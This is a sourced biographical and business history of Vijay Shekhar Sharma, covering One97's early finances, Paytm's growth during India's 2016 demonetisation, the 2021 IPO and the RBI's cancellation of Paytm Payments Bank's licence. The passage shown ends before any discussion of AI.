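# Vijay Shekhar Sharma: From Aligarh to One97 Communications, Paytm and Public Comment on AI

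## From Aligarh to One97 Communications, 1978 to 2010

Vijay Shekhar Sharma is an Indian entrepreneur who founded the mobile-services company One97 Communications in 2000 and still runs it. One97 owns Paytm, a payments brand that Sharma launched in 2010. The name is short for "Pay Through Mobile", according to Man's World India's *The Billion-Dollar Savant*. In November 2021 One97 held India's then-largest initial public offering (IPO). *The rise and stunning fall of Paytm* (Gordon, 2024) reported that a central bank crackdown just over two years later threatened the business's survival. On 24 April 2026, according to Caproasia, the central bank cancelled the licence of Paytm Payments Bank, in which Sharma held the majority. Sharma publicly warned about artificial intelligence in 2023 and in 2026 argued for building it.

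The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is India's central bank, and it licenses both banks and mobile wallets. A mobile wallet is an app account that the user loads with money and then spends at shops or sends to other people. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a shared national system that lets people move money instantly between bank accounts by phone, without loading it first. A payments bank may take small deposits, issue debit cards and move money, but it may not lend. Forty-one institutions applied to open one, and 11 of them, including Paytm, had in-principle licences by August 2015, according to Euromoney's *How Paytm went big on Indian demonetization*. Indians count large sums of rupees (Rs) in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million).

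Much of what people repeat about Sharma's early life comes from interviews he gave after becoming rich. The best check on them is One 97 Communications' *Draft Red Herring Prospectus* (2021), the draft offer document for its IPO. It is the company's own account, but the company had to accept responsibility for its accuracy, and it lists every share issue back to the company's first week.

### School, college and a first company

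Sharma comes from Aligarh, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, and went to school in Harduaganj, a small town nearby. The prospectus gives his birth date as 15 July 1978, while other biographies give 7 June 1978. The fullest account of these years is a chapter that Scroll.in published from Suveen Sinha's book *The Tip of the Iceberg*. Sinha interviewed Sharma for it, so it is more detailed than the newspaper profiles but not independent of him. According to Sinha, teachers moved Sharma up a class more than once, and he finished class twelve, the last year of school, at 14. Sharma gave the age as 13 in a Firstpost interview, *I bought a TV after I sold my first company*.

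No engineering college would take a student under 15, so Sharma spent a year preparing for the entrance tests. In 1994 he won a place in electronics and communications at the Delhi College of Engineering, now Delhi Technological University. Sinha writes that Sharma was not yet 16 and needed special permission from the university, which granted it because of his high rank. Both birth dates put his sixteenth birthday in June or July of 1994, so the well-known claim that he was in college at 15 fits the tests, and perhaps the admission, better than the first term. The prospectus confirms the degree but not the year. Sharma told Firstpost that he finished in 1998, which would make him 19 if he finished before his birthday that summer.

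Sharma had studied in Hindi but chose to sit the tests in English. According to Sinha, he read English and Hindi textbooks on the same subject side by side. When he met "momentum" in the English one, he looked for the matching passage in the Hindi one and found *samveg*. This was enough for multiple-choice papers, where he read the answers first and knew from "kmph" that a question was about speed. But he struggled in lectures, and after a teacher asked him a question in English that he could not follow, he moved from the front bench to the back. According to NDTV's August 2015 profile, he then stopped attending lectures. (NDTV disclosed in the piece that One97 was an investor in its gadgets site.) He taught himself English from newspapers and second-hand copies of *Fortune* bought at Delhi's Sunday book market, and the magazines introduced him to Silicon Valley.

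In his third year Sharma and a classmate, Harinder Takhar, started a web company. Sinha calls it XS Corps and says it built content management systems, which let clients update their own websites. Sharma described it to Firstpost as a portal with web directories and a search engine. Later biographies mention neither and instead describe a website, indiasite.net, begun in 1997. XS was probably the company and indiasite.net its portal. The office was a hostel room, and a nearby shopkeeper took telephone messages. To find customers, Sharma answered job advertisements, went to the interviews and offered his company's services instead of his own. The prospectus gives some outside support for the partnership, since it lists a Harinder Pal Singh Takhar among the people who received One97 shares through stock options from 2016 on.

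The sale of this company is the first point where the reported sums conflict. Sharma is usually said to have sold it for $1 million, a figure Kunjumon (2024) repeats. (Kunjumon also says he founded the company at 15, which is too early for a third-year student.) Sharma himself told Firstpost that Living Media India, now the India Today Group, paid $500,000 in 1999 and that four partners split it. The lower figure deserves more weight because it comes from the seller, who also named the buyer and described the split. But an equal quarter would have been $125,000, or more than Rs 50 lakh at the exchange rate of the time, and Sharma recalled having Rs 2 lakh when he started One97 the following year. He had paid off family loans and put some savings aside in between, but that still leaves a large gap. Perhaps the partners did not receive the whole price in cash.

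### How One97 earned its money

The registrar in Delhi issued One97's certificate of incorporation on 22 December 2000; Kunjumon wrongly dates the company to 2001. The first two shareholders took ten shares each at Rs 10, so the company began with Rs 200 of capital. One was Sharma, and the other is named as Rakesh Shukla in the prospectus and "Rajiv Shukla" in the Firstpost interview. One97 took its name from 197, the state telephone company's number for directory enquiries.

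One97 supplied value-added services, the telephone trade's term for anything a mobile operator sells beyond calls and plain messages. It provided news, cricket scores, ringtones, jokes and exam results. The operator, not One97, billed subscribers through their monthly bill or prepaid balance, kept a part and passed the rest to One97. According to Voice&Data's *VAS TOP10*, a trade-press ranking, One97 connected its software to the core of each operator's network, and subscribers reached it through recorded voice menus, text messages, short dialled codes or the early mobile web.

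The arrangement attracts small suppliers because the operator already has the customers and the means of charging them, but late payment can leave a supplier short of cash even when it is profitable. In an invented example, One97's share comes to Rs 10 lakh a month, its salaries, servers and content cost Rs 8 lakh, and operators pay four months late. After four months the books show a profit of Rs 8 lakh, but the company has paid out Rs 32 lakh and received nothing. Growth widens the gap. If business then doubles, costs rise to Rs 16 lakh a month at once, while payments stay at Rs 10 lakh for the next four months. The firm must borrow to cover the difference, and the interest reduces an already thin margin. One slow payer can also do a lot of damage. Voice&Data found that One97's largest client still brought in 27% of its revenue in the first three quarters of the 2010 financial year.

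Sharma's recollections fit this pattern, though he blames himself as much as anyone. He told Fortune India that he borrowed from people to fund the platform, meaning to repay them as revenue came in, but he managed the cash flow badly and the loans piled up. In Outlook Business' *Defying conventional wisdom is what sets an entrepreneur apart*, he called the trouble "not a business problem but a cash flow problem". He also described slipping into his lodgings late at night to avoid the landlord, setting up email accounts and giving corporate training for Rs 500 on a good day, and walking across Delhi to save the bus fare. He told Firstpost that the crash came after the 11 September 2001 attacks and that his partner left.

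### The sale of 40 per cent

The rescue is the best-known episode of the early years. In the usual account, given by Business Insider India, Sharma's partners left him bankrupt and he had to sell 40% of the company for Rs 8 lakh. The prospectus partly supports and partly contradicts this account.

The list of share issues strongly supports the percentage in the story. On 31 March 2004 One97 issued 990,000 new shares at Rs 10 each, of which Sharma took 594,000, Peeyush Kumar Aggarwal 200,000 and Omkam Finvest 196,000. When the company issued free bonus shares in proportion to existing holdings in November 2005, 60% went to Sharma and 40% to Aggarwal, so Omkam's block had evidently passed to Aggarwal by then. The price does not match, because the 396,000 shares that Aggarwal and Omkam bought come to Rs 39.6 lakh, about five times the sum in the story. The Rs 8 lakh may have been an earlier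 loan or the price of a separate deal, since the list covers only newly issued shares. Sharma's own shares would have cost Rs 59.4 lakh, also entered as cash, which is hard to reconcile with his being unable to pay rent a year or two before.

| Date | Buyer | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Sharma and Rakesh Shukla | 20 | Rs 10 | Rs 200 |
| March 2004 | Sharma | 594,000 | Rs 10 | Rs 59.4 lakh |
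| March 2004 | Aggarwal and Omkam Finvest | 396,000 | Rs 10 | Rs 39.6 lakh |
| February 2006 | Cyberlogy (India) | 1,500,000 | Rs 75 | Rs 11.25 crore |
| March 2007 | SAIF Partners | 4,948,106 | Rs 47.85 | Rs 23.7 crore |
| December 2008 | Intel Capital (preference shares) | 2,482,759 | Rs 174 | Rs 43.2 crore |

The totals are the filing's share counts multiplied by its share prices. The filing's list of share issues is the best evidence on the company's first years, but One97 admits that the board or shareholder resolutions for most of the early issues, including those of 2004, 2006 and March 2007, are "untraceable".

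The same list bears on how poor Sharma was, and for how long. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Business Standard, that he was earning about Rs 10,000 a month in 2004–05. According to Youth Ki Awaaz (2016), around then he took a half-day job as another company's chief executive, at Rs 30,000 a month, and ran One97 in the remaining hours. Yet the bonus shares of November 2005 turned Rs 6.76 crore of accumulated profit into share capital. Some of that profit may have come from Worldwide Computer Services, a second firm that Sharma and Aggarwal owned in the same 60:40 split and merged into One97 that year, but by the end of 2005 Sharma owned three-fifths of a company with several crores of profit on its books. A founder in that position can still draw a tiny salary, and can't spend profit that operators have not yet paid over. Sharma's poverty is easy to believe for 2001 to 2003, but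 in 2005 he can only have been short of cash.

### Venture money and a failed listing

Sharma told Fortune India that he raised no money for One97 in its first seven years and did not know that venture capital existed. This is nearly right for professional investors. SAIF Partners, an Asian private equity firm, invested in March 2007, a little over six years after the founding, and its new shares made up about 26% of the company. But Aggarwal had invested three years before SAIF, and a company called Cyberlogy had paid Rs 11.25 crore in February 2006. Cyberlogy's price is odd because it valued the whole of One97 at about Rs 76 crore, while SAIF's price a year later valued it at about Rs 65 crore before SAIF's investment. Either One97 had lost value by then or Cyberlogy was not an ordinary outside investor bargaining over the price.

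From this point, outside reporting supports the filing. Intel's investment arm paid Rs 174 a share in December 2008 for just under a tenth of the company. SiliconIndia's *One97, SAIF Partners to invest $100 Million in VAS firms* also put Intel's stake below 10% in 2010, and SAIF's at about 40%. Davis (2010) reports in *SAIF increases stake in One97* that SAIF had acquired a further 10% that June. One97 issued no new shares to SAIF that year, so those shares must have come from an existing owner.

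By then One97 was a medium-sized supplier, serving 12 telephone operators in India and one each in Afghanistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh, according to The Financial Express' *One97 Communications delays IPO* (2010). Jayashree (2010), in *Value In Service*, put its sales for the 2010 financial year at Rs 119 crore, about a quarter of its rival OnMobile's, and expected it to offer shares at Rs 110 to 122. That was well below what Intel had paid for preference shares two years before, although such shares usually carry protections that ordinary shares lack.

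Sharma planned to raise Rs 120 crore on the stock exchange, a small sum in a year when 64 Indian companies raised nearly Rs 38,000 crore between them. He postponed the opening of the sale from 1 December 2010 to 13 December because markets were unsettled. Modak's *One97 taps IPO market in new, bigger avatar* reports that the company then shelved the listing at the last minute. One97 stayed private for another eleven years.

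## Paytm's growth and the 2016 cash shortage

### From phone top-ups to a wallet

Sharma launched Paytm with about $2 million in August 2010, four months before One97 shelved its listing. At first people used it to add credit to prepaid mobile phones and satellite television accounts. Customers paid Paytm when they bought credit, so in this business One97 no longer had to wait for telephone operators to pay it.

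Paytm added landline and monthly mobile bill payments in 2013, and by January 2014 it had a mobile wallet, which Indian Railways and Uber accepted. In 2015 it added electricity, gas and water bills, metro fares and school fees. In 2016 it used QR codes to bring the wallet into ordinary shops.

Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), three economists who obtained the company's records, give the clearest account of how the shop payments worked. *Shocks and Technology Adoption* describes the company only as India's leading digital wallet company, but Sun (2020), in *Learning from Episodes of Systematic Shocks*, identifies it as Paytm. Sun was well placed to know, having written for an institute linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group that was then a large shareholder in Paytm.

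The *Online Appendix for "Shocks and Technology Adoption"* (2023) lists three ways to pay with Paytm. Customers could scan the shop's QR code with the app, or enter the merchant's mobile number, after which the merchant received a code that completed the sale. From 2016, customers without a smartphone or internet access could call a toll-free number. The money went into the merchant's wallet, and the merchant could transfer it to a bank account.

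Small merchants paid no fees but faced limits on how much they could accept in payments, while large merchants paid a percentage of the money they transferred to the bank. Merchants needed a phone and a bank account but did not have to buy a card terminal. In a national household survey, 93% of households had a phone and 96% had a bank account.

### The investors

Paytm was free for small shops, so it needed outside money to grow. SAP Ventures, an American venture firm, invested $10 million in One97 in October 2011. The large sums came from China. Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate behind the Alipay wallet, bought about a quarter of One97 in February 2015. That September, Ant Financial and Alibaba invested a reported $680 million more, which raised their combined stake to 40% and made them the largest shareholders. They later gave up that position. In August 2016, an investment fund owned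 by the chipmaker MediaTek invested in One97 at a valuation of over $5 billion.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, followed in May 2017 with $1.4 billion at a valuation of over $8 billion, which implies a stake of roughly a sixth. In 2018, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway paid roughly $300 million for about 3%, according to Business Standard's *Paytm's Vijay Shekhar Sharma calls Buffett 'greatest teacher of capitalism'* (2026), though some earlier reports put the sum at $356 million. The deal valued One97 at more than $10 billion and was Berkshire's first investment in an Indian startup. Berkshire said at the time that Buffett had not been involved, so the investment was less of a personal endorsement than people often assume. Berkshire held the shares for about five years and sold them at a loss. When Buffett died in December 2026, Sharma called the investment "one of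 the proudest moments of my entrepreneurial journey". The American fund manager T. Rowe Price, together with Ant and SoftBank, invested a further $1 billion in November 2019.

### November 2016

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would cease to be legal tender at midnight. Those notes made up 86.4% of the value of currency in circulation. The stated aims of the measure, known in India as demonetisation, were to expose people holding large amounts of undeclared cash and to remove forged notes. Holders had until 30 December to deposit the old notes in a bank, and banks were to hand out new 500- and 2,000-rupee notes.

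To keep the plan secret, the RBI had not printed and distributed enough new notes beforehand, so people could deposit old cash much faster than they could withdraw new cash. Currency in circulation fell by almost half in November and kept falling in December. At first, the RBI limited withdrawals to Rs 4,000 per card per day at cash machines and Rs 20,000 per week from an account. In a survey of 214 households in Mumbai slums, cited in the economists' appendix, 88% had waited more than an hour for a bank or cash machine in the first ten days, and a quarter more than four hours.

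People who had deposited their old notes could still spend the balance by card, cheque or phone, which is why the shortage helped Paytm so much. The shortage was brief. The RBI lifted the cash machine limits at the end of January 2017, and by February cash was broadly back to normal.

On the morning of 9 November, hours after the announcement, Paytm ran full-page newspaper advertisements with Modi's photograph, congratulating him on "the boldest decision in the financial history of independent India" and inviting readers to join in. Arvind Kejriwal, then chief minister of Delhi, called Paytm the biggest beneficiary of the announcement and asked what the deal was. Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, joked that Paytm stood for "Pay to Modi". In March 2017 the government told parliament that Paytm had apologised for using the prime minister's picture without permission.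 Paytm also had to change a television advertisement that told people to stop the drama and use Paytm, after viewers complained that it mocked people suffering from the shortage.

The complaint about the photograph was fair, but the speed of the advertisement does not by itself support the suggestion of a deal. A company selling an alternative to cash had good reason to book newspaper space that night.

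### Made by the shock, or ready for it?

The simplest explanation for Paytm's success is demonetisation. Its payment app had been growing modestly when cash, its main competitor, suddenly became almost unobtainable. According to the economists' figures, the number of transactions at merchants rose by more than 150% in the first week and their value by almost 200%, and weekly growth stayed at around 100% for the first month. In *The Real Effects of Mobile Money*, an International Monetary Fund working paper based on Paytm's transactions, Patnam and Yao (2020) also write that the policy prompted a surge in the use of mobile money.

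On the other reading, Paytm was already well placed to grow, and the cash shortage made that growth come sooner. *Digital Payments and its Discontents* traces the earlier spread of mobile phones, digital wallets and the national identity scheme Aadhaar, which had enrolled over a billion people. Paytm was by far the largest wallet company, its QR codes were free, and the MediaTek investment had valued One97 at over $5 billion ten weeks before Modi's speech. Much of Paytm's rise in valuation came before the shortage, but valuations reflect investors' hopes, and shopkeepers' behaviour is better evidence of what changed.

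The two readings differ most over what should have happened after cash returned. If people used Paytm only because they had no notes, they should have stopped around February 2017. If Paytm was growing quickly anyway, its use should have grown no faster in places that ran short of cash than elsewhere.

### How a short shortage can have a lasting effect

Crouzet and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what economists call a complementarity, in which merchants gain from each other's adoption. As more shops accept the wallet, more customers install it, and other shops gain more by accepting it too.

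In a simplified version with invented numbers, cash is worth 10 to a merchant and the wallet is worth 6 + 8X, where X is the share of merchants using it. At X = 0 the wallet is worth only 6, so no merchant wants to go first. At X = 1 it is worth 14, so every merchant would be better off if all of them switched. The wallet and cash are worth the same at X = 0.5, and the wallet is worth more only above that share.

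Now suppose a shortage cuts the value of cash to 5. The wallet is then worth more than cash even to the first merchant who switches, so every merchant gains by switching. But merchants take time to switch, and the outcome depends on how many accept the wallet when the value of cash returns to 10. Suppose 10% of merchants in one town already accept the wallet because their own customers ask for it, and 30% do in another. In both towns, another 10% of merchants switch in each of the three months of the shortage.

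| | Town far from existing users | Town near existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Share using the wallet before the shortage | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share when cash returns | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Value of the wallet at that point | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Value of cash at that point | 10 | 10 |
| What merchants do next | Drift back to cash | Keep joining |

The same shortage permanently changes the second town but not the first. A longer shortage would have pushed both past the halfway mark. The example leaves out, among other things, that real shops can take both cash and the wallet and that merchants think about the future. But it yields two predictions the economists could check. New merchants should keep joining after cash returns, and the effect should be larger where the wallet was already common.

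### What the merchant data show

The economists had weekly sales from May 2016 to June 2017 for the million most active merchants on the wallet's QR product for small and medium-sized shops. National totals could not isolate the effect of the cash shortage, because other things changed at the same time. For example, the government offered small discounts on fuel and rail tickets bought electronically, and the wallet company ran national campaigns to win customers. So the economists compared districts with cash shortages of different severity.

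The researchers could not observe the local shortage directly, so they estimated it from the location of currency chests, the bank branches that receive new notes from the RBI and distribute them locally. New notes reached people more slowly where the banks with chests held a small share of local deposits. The RBI had set up this network long before 2016, so it can't have been a response to demonetisation. Deposit data also support the measure. In the last quarter of 2016, deposits grew more in the districts it marked as short of cash, as expected if people were depositing old notes and could not withdraw new ones. In other quarters the link was weak or absent.

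Paytm use rose more in districts with worse cash shortages. A district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage (a typical gap between districts) saw a 55% larger rise in the amount paid through the wallet and a 20% larger rise in the number of merchants using it. Paytm use had followed similar trends across districts beforehand, and a nationwide campaign cannot easily explain why those trends diverged in November. This is strong evidence that Paytm would not have grown as fast without the shortage.

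Merchants did not leave as cash returned. Growth slowed in January and dipped slightly in early February, which the economists put down to a small fee that the company announced and then cancelled, but new merchants in the harder-hit districts were still joining at a faster rate in the spring. By contrast, hardly anyone took out a new debit card, although people who already had cards used them more.

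The second prediction also held. The economists classed nine districts, including Delhi, Mumbai, Bangalore and Kolkata, as hubs where more than 500 merchants used the wallet before the shock. Among districts in the same state, each additional 50 kilometres from the nearest hub was associated with a 19% smaller increase in the amount paid. This pattern could instead reflect distance from big cities with more interest in technology. That explanation is less likely because the economists allowed for distance to the state capital and found that distance from a hub did not predict the take-up of mobile phones, bank accounts or online loans, though they admit that nobody can rule it out completely.

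Merchants' use of the wallet seems to have grown partly because the network grew, and not only because they learned from their neighbours how to use it. Merchants who were already using it in October 2016, and so had little left to learn, doubled their number of transactions by the following May. In a small online survey of about 430 Indian adults who had taken up electronic payments in that period, 75% gave as a reason that the shops or customers they dealt with used them, while 44% had learned about them from friends and family. The survey is weaker evidence because its sample was not representative.

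Crouzet and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the formula above to the data. With the normal value of cash set at 1, they estimate the wallet's value at 0.974 + 0.062X. A merchant would earn 2.6% less by accepting the wallet than by accepting cash if no other merchants in the district used it, and 3.6% more if all of them did. These differences are small, which fits a product that cost almost nothing to adopt. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that the shortage cut the value of cash by 21.5%, well above the 14.2% needed for merchants to start switching in a district with no users.

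In this model, about 45% of the longer-run response came from merchants gaining from each other's adoption. By the end of May 2017, the share of small shops using the wallet had risen by about 6.5 percentage points, on a scale that counts the five districts with the highest use as full adoption. Without this mutual benefit, the rise would have been about 3 points smaller and already fading.

The 45% is the least certain of the study's results because it depends on the model, especially on how quickly people went back to valuing cash as before. The economists assume this took about 90 days. If it took 240, the share falls to about 25%. Merchants in the fitted model also reconsider how they take payment only once every six months on average, so some of those still using the wallet in May may have kept it only because they had not yet reconsidered. The company's data stop in June 2017, too early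 to show whether they later dropped it, although RBI figures for all wallets show rapid growth until at least the end of 2019.

The evidence suggests that the shortage caused a large part of Paytm's growth in late 2016 and early 2017, and that growth was strongest where Paytm had already signed up merchants. A wallet with no existing users would probably have gained much less from the shortage. The study used data from only one company, so it cannot show how much more Paytm gained than rival wallets such as MobiKwik, which faced the same shortage.

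It also doesn't establish whether demonetisation, which helped Paytm grow, was good for India. The economists state that they do not show a net benefit, and they found that household consumption fell temporarily in the harder-hit districts. Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues studied the wider damage using employment surveys and satellite images of lights at night. According to Sun, they found that the shortage cut employment and output by at least 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016.

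### UPI and the loss of the wallet's advantage

By the spring of 2017, Paytm had a network that was hard to copy. A wallet is a closed system in which the customer and the shop both need an account with the same company, so the largest network attracts new users. UPI, which had gone live a few months before demonetisation, removed that protection because a customer of any UPI app can pay a shop that signed up through another. In the invented example, X now counts the merchants on every app. Each shop that Paytm persuaded to accept UPI became as useful to its rivals' customers as to Paytm's own.

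PhonePe, an Indian payments app, and Google could therefore compete without first building a wallet business. Google launched its app in September 2017 as Tez and later renamed it Google Pay. The wallet's one remaining advantage in the early years was convenience. A columnist complained in ThePrint that UPI users had to switch to their bank's app and approve every payment, however small. Paytm added UPI to its own app, and by 2018 its merchants could take wallet, UPI and card payments straight into a bank account.

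UPI has since reduced wallets to a small share of India's payments. In the first half of 2026, UPI handled 86.7% of the country's payment transactions, while prepaid instruments, the category that includes wallets, handled 3.5%, according to the news agency IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). In November 2026, UPI handled 24.72 billion transactions worth Rs 31.13 lakh crore, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

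Paytm trails PhonePe and Google Pay in UPI payments. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of UPI transactions and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026), leaving 23% for Paytm and every other app combined. The two leaders' joint share had fallen from 85.1% to 77% in two years, and Paytm is probably one of the apps that benefited. At the start of 2026 Paytm reported that it had gained share among consumers for three quarters in a row, and that the value of its consumer UPI payments had grown by 35% in nine months, against 16% for the industry. But in November 2026 Business Standard's *Big on UPI, behind on RuPay* (2026) still counted it among the leaders' smaller rivals.

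Regulation may still help Paytm. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, wants to limit each app to 30% of transactions, and an app above the limit would have to stop signing up new users. The corporation has postponed the deadline twice, most recently to 31 December 2026, and will probably postpone it again.

A larger share of UPI payments would not by itself bring Paytm much money, because merchants do not currently pay the usual percentage fee on them. Paytm has instead turned to renting equipment to shops, such as the Soundbox, a small speaker introduced in 2019 that announces each payment aloud so the shopkeeper need not check a phone. Paytm had 1.44 crore device subscriptions by the end of 2025.

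## The 2021 share sale and the loss of the payments bank

### The IPO and its price

By 2021 more than 20 million merchants accepted Paytm, but the business had yet to make a profit. One97's operating loss was Rs 1,655 crore in the year to March 2021, down from Rs 2,468 crore the year before. Eleven years after shelving its first attempt to go public, One97 opened an IPO of Rs 18,300 crore (about $2.5 billion) on 8 November 2021, according to Scroll.in's *Paytm shares fall over 27% after getting listed in the markets*, and trading began on 18 November. The issue price of Rs 2,150 a share valued the company at about $18.7 billion.

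More than half of the money went to existing shareholders. According to S&P Global (2021), new shares accounted for Rs 8,300 crore and existing shares for Rs 10,000 crore. Anand, Phartiyal and Chander reported for Reuters, in *Paytm sinks on debut as India's biggest IPO irks some investors*, that Ant cut its stake from 28% to 23% and that SoftBank's Vision Fund went down to 16%. Sharma sold shares worth Rs 402 crore ($54 million), and his remaining holding was worth $1.69 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

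On their first day of trading, Paytm's shares opened about 9% below the issue price, at Rs 1,950 on the National Stock Exchange and Rs 1,955 on the Bombay exchange, according to PTI's *Paytm shares make tepid debut; list with over 9 pc discount* (2021). They closed 27% below the issue price, at Rs 1,560.80 and Rs 1,564 respectively. By the afternoon of the next trading day, they had lost another 12.5%.

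Critics had objected to the price beforehand. The brokerage Macquarie valued the shares at Rs 1,200, little more than half the issue price. Mukherji (2021) reported in *Paytm staged India’s largest-ever IPO, then flopped in its debut* that Macquarie thought Paytm had spread itself over too many businesses and that UPI was making its wallet unimportant. Macquarie also expected that Paytm would need to lend, because handling payments would never earn much. The group's bank, however, was not allowed to lend.

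Sumeet Singh of Aequitas Research compared Paytm with Zomato, a loss-making food delivery company that had listed in July. Paytm's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus debt minus cash) was 27 times its expected gross profit for the financial year 2024, against 21.3 times for Zomato. At Zomato's multiple, Paytm's shares would have cost roughly Rs 1,700, or somewhat more after allowing for its cash. Demand was also thin. Quartz reported that investors applied for only 1.89 times the shares on offer, and Singh believed most Indian institutions had stayed away.

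The case for the price rested on growth and the merchant network. S&P Global noted that Paytm courted small businesses while PhonePe and Google Pay concentrated on consumers, and that merchants cost less to market to and were less likely to leave. Payments to merchants through the app had more than doubled in a year, to about Rs 1.5 lakh crore in the first quarter of 2021. Sharma told Reuters that it "takes a lot for someone to understand" a new business model. Mukherji (2021) reported in *Paytm stock plummets for a 2nd straight day* that Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the stockbroker Zerodha, liked the company but not its price.

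The later record also favours the critics, and one day's trading is weak evidence of a company's worth. On 31 January 2024, before investors could react to the RBI's harshest restrictions, the shares closed at about Rs 761, already 65% below the issue price. Overpricing does not explain the whole loss, because technology shares had fallen around the world in 2022 and the RBI had stopped the bank from taking new customers that March. Profits also came later than One97 had hoped. In July 2021 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company might break even in late 2022 or early 2023, but its current run of profitable quarters began only in the spring of 2025.

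### What the bank did for Paytm

Paytm Payments Bank was a separate company. Sharma owned 51% and One97 49%, though The Paypers mistakenly gives One97 the majority. The bank formally opened in November 2017. Paytm could not easily run without it, because One97 had transferred its wallet business to the bank, as the RBI required. The bank also held customers' savings accounts and issued travel cards and FASTags, the windscreen tags that pay road tolls automatically.

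People without an account at Paytm Payments Bank often depended on it too. A customer might pay a shop from an account at another bank, using a UPI address ending in "@paytm". Paytm Payments Bank operated those addresses, which connected the app to UPI. It also held One97's nodal accounts, where customers' payments were held before they reached merchants. If Paytm Payments Bank stopped working, One97 would have to find other banks to provide these services.

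The structure was risky for One97's shareholders. A breach of the rules at the bank could cut off much of One97's revenue, but One97 owned less than half of the bank, and Sharma personally held the controlling stake.

### From a stop on new customers to liquidation

The bank had to stop opening accounts in June 2018, after an RBI audit raised concerns about how it signed up customers, and could not resume until January 2019. In October 2021, a month before One97's listing, the RBI fined it Rs 1 crore. According to Money9's *RBI fines Paytm Payments Bank Rs 1cr for non-compliance* (2021), the bank had submitted inaccurate information when it applied for a final certificate of authorisation.

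On 11 March 2022 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) again told the bank to stop taking new customers and ordered an outside audit of its computer systems. Existing customers could carry on as before. The only reason the RBI gave in *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under section 35 A* (2022) was "certain material supervisory concerns".

In October 2023, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) fined Paytm Payments Bank Rs 5.39 crore. The fine took nothing away from customers, but it came with the most specific findings that the RBI published. The RBI's *RBI imposes monetary penalty on Paytm Payments Bank Limited* (2023) lists breaches of its rules on customer identification, maximum balances, the reporting of cyber security incidents and the security of mobile banking. Several breaches concerned payout services, which businesses use to send money to many people. Madhyamam's *Breach of norms* reports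 that the bank had not identified the beneficial owners of some of these businesses (the people who own or control them), monitored their payouts or assessed how risky they were. These checks are meant to make money laundering harder, but the bank's failure to carry them out doesn't establish that anyone laundered money.

The Reserve Bank of India issued the decisive order on 31 January 2024, writing that the system audit and a follow-up check by outside auditors had revealed "persistent non-compliances and continued material supervisory concerns". The order barred customers from paying money into their accounts or topping up their wallets, FASTags and travel cards after 29 February. The bank also had to stop providing transfers, bill payments and UPI. Customers could still withdraw or spend their existing balances and receive refunds, cashback and interest.

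On 16 February the RBI postponed the deadline to 15 March because customers and merchants might need more time. The RBI's *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A* (2024) also stated that people could keep using transfers and UPI to withdraw their remaining money. From then on the bank mainly paid out old balances.

That lasted for two years. In February 2026 RBI officials discussed whether to merge the bank with another or cancel its licence, according to The Paypers, which cites Reuters. Airtel Payments Bank had shown informal interest the year before, but the talks did not lead to a deal. On 24 April 2026 the RBI cancelled the licence, the first time it had cancelled a payments bank's licence.

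The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI cancels the Licence of Paytm Payments Bank Limited* (2026) gives four grounds:

- The bank had conducted its affairs in a way that harmed the bank and its depositors.
- The general character of its management was prejudicial to depositors and to the public interest.
- Letting the bank continue would serve no useful purpose or public interest.
- The bank had failed to comply with the conditions of its licence.

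The cancellation ended the bank's remaining business, and depositors had to recover any money left there through its winding up. The RBI said the bank had enough liquidity to repay all its deposits. The Delhi High Court ordered the winding up on 8 July and appointed Girikumar M Nair, a former State Bank of India manager, as liquidator on 22 July, according to the RBI's *Winding up of Paytm Payments Bank Limited* (2026).

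### Whether the action was fair

In February 2024, Sharma publicly reassured users that the app would keep working after the deadline, and he described the order to analysts as a big speed bump. The heads of several other Indian internet companies, including Policybazaar and MakeMyTrip, protested more openly. They asked the government and the RBI to review restrictions they considered disproportionate, and warned of the effect on other financial start-ups. Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, answered that the RBI restricts a business only after long private discussions have failed, and that its measures match the seriousness of the problem.

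News organisations published more serious allegations, mostly from unnamed sources. Some reported that large numbers of accounts lacked proper identification and that more than a thousand customers shared a single tax number. The bank had also denied a 2022 report that its data had reached firms in China. The RBI's releases on its orders contain none of these claims. In March 2024, India's Financial Intelligence Unit fined the bank Rs 5.49 crore for failing in its duties under the money laundering law. That case involved businesses that had moved money from illegal online gambling through accounts at the bank.

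The RBI has the better argument on whether it needed to act. It first intervened in 2018, and almost two years passed between its stop on new customers and its order of January 2024. Sharma conceded in July 2024 that the company should have done better and met its responsibilities more fully. The bank's ability to repay depositors does not rebut the complaint, because a bank with plenty of cash can still fail to check whose money it moves.

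It is harder to judge how severe the action had to be, because the RBI did not publish the audits. The RBI originally gave customers and merchants 29 days' notice, and the extension suggests that this was too short. The third ground for cancellation is also partly circular, because a bank that has been unable to take deposits for two years serves little purpose, whatever its earlier conduct.

### Moving to other banks, and what it cost

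Sharma resigned as the bank's part-time chairman and left its board on 26 February 2024. To help keep the Paytm app running, the RBI had asked the National Payments Corporation of India on 23 February to consider letting One97 offer UPI through other banks (Reserve Bank of India, *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A*, 2024). Four or five banks that could handle large volumes would take over the "@paytm" addresses, and Paytm could not add new UPI users until the existing ones had moved. The corporation approved the plan on 14 March, a day before the deadline, with Yes Bank, Axis Bank, HDFC Bank and State Bank of India as partners. Paytm did not get permission to sign up new UPI users again until October.

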